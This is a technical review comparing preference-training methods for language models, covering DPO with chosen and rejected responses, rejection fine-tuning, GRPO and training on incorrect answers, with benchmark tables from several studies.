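If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well. Suppose a trait appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen generator's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected generator's. Guessing the chosen response from that trait alone, and flipping a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability

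$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen generator puts its final answer in a box 90% of the time and the other generator does so 20% of the time. Picking the response with the box, and guessing when both or neither has one, identifies the chosen response in 85% of pairs. That is more often than GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels in Geng's data. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because they still differ in how often they box their answers. SFT on the chosen responses would also teach the model to box its answers, but DPO can exaggerate the habit, as with the emojis and the headings.

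Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and an AI judge labeled them. They then regenerated the responses with pairs of models from the same family. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks after DPO.

| Student | Original data | Average of five generator pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
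| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Each single pair gave a far smaller average gain than the original data. The pair that the Olmo 3 team used, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, changed these four students' averages by only −0.14 to +0.32 points. OLMo 2 1B, the model for which the prompts were collected, gained 4.80 points from the original data and lost an average of 0.14 from the pairs.

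The generators were easy to tell apart. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs. For an Olmo 2 pair with little difference in length, a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and answer markers, ranked a chosen maths solution above a rejected one 83% of the time, and for another pair it was right essentially every time. During DPO, the students learned to rank the single-pair responses correctly far more often than those in the original data, yet training on the single-pair responses improved their benchmark scores less.

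This pattern is consistent with the model learning superficial habits, but it doesn't prove that those habits caused the poor results. The test with nine generators has a similar weakness. Curci and colleagues ranked the generators by benchmarks that included IFEval, and most of the improvement over single pairs was on IFEval. The new pairs may simply have had a larger gap in instruction following between the chosen and rejected responses.

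It is also unclear why single pairs worked for Geng's students but not for these. One possible explanation is that the chosen responses in Geng's best dataset were slightly shorter than the rejected ones, so DPO couldn't succeed by making answers longer. But the Olmo 2 pairs also had little length bias, and they did no better than the others on OLMo 2 1B. The studies also used different prompts, generators and students, and neither included a test of the other's data on its own student. Curci and colleagues trained only with DPO, so their results don't show whether SFT on the same chosen responses would have done better.

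### Why another study found that chosen quality dominates

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concluded that the quality of the chosen responses matters far more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses, which seems to be the opposite of Geng's conclusion. Both studies trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

Differences in response quality explain much of the difference in results. SFT on the best responses in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* nearly tripled the student's AlpacaEval 2 score, so those responses were well above its level and it could learn a lot by imitating them. Geng's weak datasets used generators near or below the student's level, where SFT does harm and only the contrast between chosen and rejected responses can help.

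The studies also held different things fixed. When *What Matters in Data for DPO?* improved the chosen response and kept the rejected one fixed, the quality gap between them widened too. Its separate test of the gap used only datasets with substantial average gaps. Geng's 21 datasets included very small gaps, and the gap stopped mattering once it was large enough. Both findings can hold if the gap has to pass a minimum and widening it further adds little. The two studies scored quality on different scales, so we can't check whether the gaps in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* all pass Geng's threshold.

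The choice of benchmark makes the disagreement look larger. The strongest evidence that the quality of the chosen responses matters most comes from AlpacaEval 2, one of 11 benchmarks in Geng's average. A 10-point change on it moves that average by less than one point. In Geng's results, AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 15.8 to 36.1 across the three small-model datasets, while the average ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4.

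In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, training with even the lowest tier of chosen responses doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, a gain more than half as large as the best tier's. So mediocre chosen responses are enough for a large improvement when the rejected ones are clearly worse, and better chosen responses increase that improvement. The studies' results still differ on how much better chosen responses help once they are as good as the student's own. Geng's average levels off at about that point, but AlpacaEval 2 scores could still be rising without the average showing it.

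A developer can test whether the chosen responses are better than the model's own by running SFT on a small set of them. If the model gets worse, training on more responses of the same kind with a chosen-only loss won't help, but pairing them with clearly worse ones for DPO may still improve the model.

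## What do tasks with checkable answers show?

A program can compare a model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run tests on the model's code. For factual questions, another language model can check the answer against a reference. These checks label each response right or wrong on its own, without comparing it to another response. They also take little effort, so researchers can sample many answers to each problem and train on the correct ones, the incorrect ones or both.

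### Rejection fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning is the chosen-only method for tasks with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker discards those with a wrong final answer, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Developers usually repeat this with samples from the updated model. RAFT and STaR are versions of rejection fine-tuning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats RAFT-type methods as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0.

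### Whole solutions as chosen and rejected responses

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared chosen-only training with DPO on Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from 2023. They had the model write 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to make at least 55,000 pairs. They built similar pairs for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table shows accuracy on the test sets.

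| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Plain DPO scored lower than SFT on both sets of maths problems, but DPO with an added likelihood term on the correct solutions scored higher than both. Its gain over SFT was large on GSM8K but only 0.9 points on MATH, which could be due to chance. The last row isn't a fair comparison with SFT, because Pang and colleagues ran SFT on the correct solutions for only one round. When they doubled the data for a single round, SFT rose to 66.9% on GSM8K and DPO with the added term rose to 74.8%.

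Pang and colleagues divided the likelihood term by the length of the solution, which made it small. With their α = 1 and β = 0.1, it exceeds DPO's contribution on a 200-token solution only when the margin reaches about 3. On GSM8K, the term still kept the likelihood of the correct solutions from falling. SFT on the correct solutions raised the likelihood of the incorrect ones almost as much as that of the correct ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne had found the same on dialogues.

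The likelihood term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding it to repeated rounds of DPO on maths problems made the results worse, and attributes this to the term narrowing the model's range of answers. The best model in that work had already been through three epochs of SFT, so it may have had little to gain from more imitation.

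### Finding the wrong step

A solution with a wrong final answer can contain many good steps, and DPO lowers the probability of all of them. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested whether finding the bad step makes incorrect solutions more useful. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on them with SFT.

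Rejection fine-tuning on the models' own correct solutions worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems. Part of the benefit came from the source of the solutions, since training on the model's own solution beat training on the stronger model's by more than one percentage point even with only one solution per problem. The base model already assigned a higher likelihood to its fine-tuned version's solutions than to the stronger model's, and Setlur and colleagues argue that such text is easier to learn from without memorising it.

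Adding more correct solutions to the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually hurt. One explanation is that the checker compares only final answers, so a solution with a bad step still passes if it ends correctly. To test this, Setlur and colleagues trained a model on solutions that reached the correct answer despite inserted steps that usually lead to a wrong one. It did worse than the model that had written the solutions.

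DPO on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions did no better than SFT, even after they tuned β. Their alternative, per-step DPO, works as follows:

1. Take an incorrect solution and sample several continuations from the end of each step.
2. Estimate from these how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from there. Suppose the chances after four steps are 80%, 75%, 0% and 0%.
3. Cut the solution off after the first step with the lowest chance, here step 3, and use what remains as the rejected response.

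A step's advantage is the change in this chance from the previous step, which is −0.75 for step 3. Per-step DPO helped as much as giving SFT eight times as many problems. This is a smaller gain than it sounds, because the error rate fell slowly with more data, roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

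Setlur and colleagues also prove something that makes the role of the incorrect solutions clearer. If the two responses in each pair share every step up to the one in question, and a rule based on advantages picks the better step, DPO has the same optimum as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of step $y_i$. Every weight $e^{A_i/\beta}$ is positive, so this is imitation of the model's own solutions, correct and incorrect, with almost no weight on the bad steps. In theory, then, the benefit comes from knowing which steps are bad, and a developer could get it without a loss that pushes anything down. A chosen-only loss with one weight per solution can't do this, because it has to treat the good and bad steps of a solution alike.

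### Rejection sampling against policy gradients

The success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 made reinforcement learning with a checker the usual approach to maths and code. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several solutions per problem and weights each by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one solution out of four is correct, it gets a weight of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every weight is zero.

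Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. In each round, the model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. They tuned every method separately and averaged accuracy over three maths benchmarks.

| Training | Incorrect solutions used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
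| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Repeated DPO | Yes | 48.8 | |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 and 0.8 points, even though it also trains on all the incorrect solutions. Both RAFT methods beat repeated DPO.

RAFT++ differs from RAFT by correcting for changes in the policy since the solutions were sampled. Each round's solutions are used for several updates, and the policy changes after each one. RAFT++ weights every token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and stops raising a token's probability once this ratio passes a limit. On Qwen, this correction added 3.8 points, far more than GRPO gained from using the incorrect solutions. Weighting by the ratio without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

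RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to RAFT++'s much faster drop in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model with low entropy rarely generates new approaches. Loosening the limit on how much a token's probability can rise kept Llama's entropy steadier and improved its later results, so part of the problem can be fixed without training on incorrect solutions.

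Some of those solutions hurt performance. With a reward of +1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones, REINFORCE did worse than plain RAFT for Llama. Dropping problems where all four solutions were incorrect helped more than dropping those where all four were correct. GRPO drops both automatically, and Xiong and colleagues find that this accounts for most of its advantage over REINFORCE.

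### Training on incorrect answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight new solutions per problem. One run only raised the likelihood of correct solutions, and another only lowered the likelihood of incorrect ones.

They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5%. Its average pass@k over the two problems is 32.5% for $k=1$ and 98% for $k=64$. If training changes the two probabilities to 95% and 0.1%, average pass@1 rises to 48%, but average pass@64 falls to 53%.

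| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 4 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 83.7 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 87.1 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

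With one sample, all the trained models score similarly. With more samples, the model trained only on correct solutions falls behind the other trained models, and on MATH it scores below the untrained model from four samples on. The AIME scores at k = 256 are much weaker evidence, because AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

The difference was larger for Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Training on correct answers alone did not improve its MATH score, while training on incorrect answers alone raised it to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model reaches when it reasons at length.

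Both models come from the Qwen family and were already strong at maths. A model that rarely finds a correct solution has fewer good alternatives when training makes its mistakes less likely, which may be why Llama did badly with REINFORCE. Training on incorrect answers alone also made the model worse after several hundred steps, but keeping the correct solutions at one-tenth weight prevented that.

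### Why training on correct answers reduces diversity

Zhu and colleagues explain their result by how each update changes token probabilities. Raising the probability of a token in a correct solution lowers that of every alternative, including other good ones. Lowering the probability of a token in an incorrect solution raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probability, so most of the increase goes to tokens that were already likely. Consistent with this explanation, entropy dropped quickly in training on correct solutions and stayed near its original level in training on incorrect ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly concludes that positive samples sharpen correct reasoning, negative samples promote exploration, and training needs both.

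The explanation is incomplete, because with perfectly fresh samples the two kinds of training take the same step on average. A model's own samples have an average score of zero. Splitting that average into correct and incorrect answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1_{\text{correct}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1_{\text{incorrect}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

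where $\mathbf 1$ is one if the answer is of the stated kind and zero otherwise. The left side is the average step from raising correct answers, and the right side is the average step from lowering incorrect ones.

The equality also means that training on correct answers alone can identify a wrong step. Suppose a model is equally likely to take either of two next steps, one leading to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. On average, either kind of training raises the first step's logit by 0.15 times the learning rate and lowers the second's by the same amount, although eight samples per problem give a noisy estimate of these averages.

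This sampling noise partly explains the difference between training on correct answers and training on incorrect ones. Suppose a problem has two correct methods that the model uses equally often. If it happens to sample the first, training on correct answers might raise that method's probability to 62%, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. Repeated many times, this tends to leave only one of the two correct methods. Training on incorrect answers changes nothing here, because there are none. If both methods are wrong, lowering the probability of the sampled one makes the other more likely to be sampled next, so the two stay roughly balanced.

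Real runs depart from the equality in other ways. Zhu and colleagues use each batch for several updates, limit how far each token's probability can move, and divide by the length of the solution.

Their claim that negative examples spread probability is compatible with the squeezing effect, in which pushing down a rejected token concentrates probability on the most likely one. Both follow from the same formula, and which one occurs depends on how likely the rejected token is. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, pushing down the rarest raises the first to 0.88, as in the earlier example. An equally large step against the first token gives 0.73, 0.26 and 0.01, which is more evenly spread. A model's fresh mistakes consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, but rejected responses in a fixed dataset become less likely as training continues, so pushing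 against them is more apt to narrow the distribution.

### Four methods on the same factual questions

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of training on short factual questions, with no reasoning before the answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and removed test questions about the same facts as the training questions.

- SFT trained on the reference answers.
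- DPO used the same reference answers as chosen responses. The rejected response was the starting model's most common wrong answer among 16 samples, and these pairs never changed.
- Rejection fine-tuning drew five new answers per question in each round and kept one correct answer, for up to 15 rounds.
- Reinforcement learning used GRPO, also with five answers per question.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

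| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| GRPO | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

GRPO clearly did best on three of the four sets. No method helped on SimpleQA, where the models almost never answer correctly. DPO did no better than SFT overall and much worse on PopQA, so adding a fixed wrong answer to each correct one either didn't help or did harm here. However, Yang and colleagues don't report tuning DPO's β, and a poorly chosen β may have worsened its results.

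Rejection fine-tuning was unstable on Llama, where accuracy on Natural Questions rose and then collapsed. Each run ended when accuracy on held-out questions stopped improving.

The gains from GRPO came mostly from answers the models could already produce occasionally. After training, one or two samples often did as well as 16 or 32 had before, while with 256 samples the untrained models did nearly as well as the trained ones. The most useful training questions were those the starting model got wrong in all 128 trial samples. They made up about 18% of the data, and training on them alone gave about 83% of the full gain. The model occasionally answered one of them correctly during training, and GRPO then made that answer more likely.

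### Fresh samples or negative examples?

Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage comes from combining fresh samples with negative feedback. Their results show that fixed negatives aren't enough, but GRPO and rejection fine-tuning differ in more than their use of incorrect answers. Both methods count as on-policy, but GRPO's samples were much fresher. Rejection fine-tuning drew new samples at most 15 times, while GRPO drew them for every batch, or about 625 times over eight passes through 10,000 questions with 128 questions per batch.

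The number of samples doesn't explain the difference. Rejection fine-tuning could draw up to 75 answers per question and GRPO drew 40, so GRPO didn't have more chances to find a rare correct answer.

The maths experiments better separate the effect of using incorrect solutions from the effect of stale samples. Zhu and colleagues renewed the samples equally often in every run, and using incorrect solutions made little difference to single-answer accuracy. GRPO beat training on correct solutions alone by 2.2 points on MATH and trailed it by 1.3 points on AIME 2025. In Xiong's comparison, the gap between GRPO and RAFT++ was under one point. On Natural Questions, GRPO beat rejection fine-tuning by 9.4 points. If factual recall behaves like maths, staleness accounts for a good part of that gap. A Natural Questions run that trains on correct answers alone and renews them for every batch would show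 whether it does.

In maths, the clearest benefit of training on incorrect answers is therefore more diverse solutions. Diversity matters to a developer who samples many solutions and keeps the best. It also matters during long training runs, because a model that stops exploring also stops improving. It matters less for a short factual question with one correct answer.

### Which incorrect answers help?

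*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) proposes training a separate model to write incorrect solutions with plausible reasoning and using these as negative examples. The idea builds on a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random incorrect answers.

For code, Cai and colleagues found almost the reverse. Using failed solutions to unrelated problems as the rejected responses gave DPO most of its benefit. However, their chosen responses came from GPT-4o, and the choice of rejected response tends to matter more when the model being trained writes both responses.

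Models can also benefit from imitating incorrect answers. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Tian and colleagues showed in 2026 that training directly on incorrect reasoning can improve a model on subjects outside its training data. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results on weak reasoning pairs, where DPO helped even when the chosen solution was wrong. Rejection fine-tuning discards all incorrect solutions, including any good steps in them.
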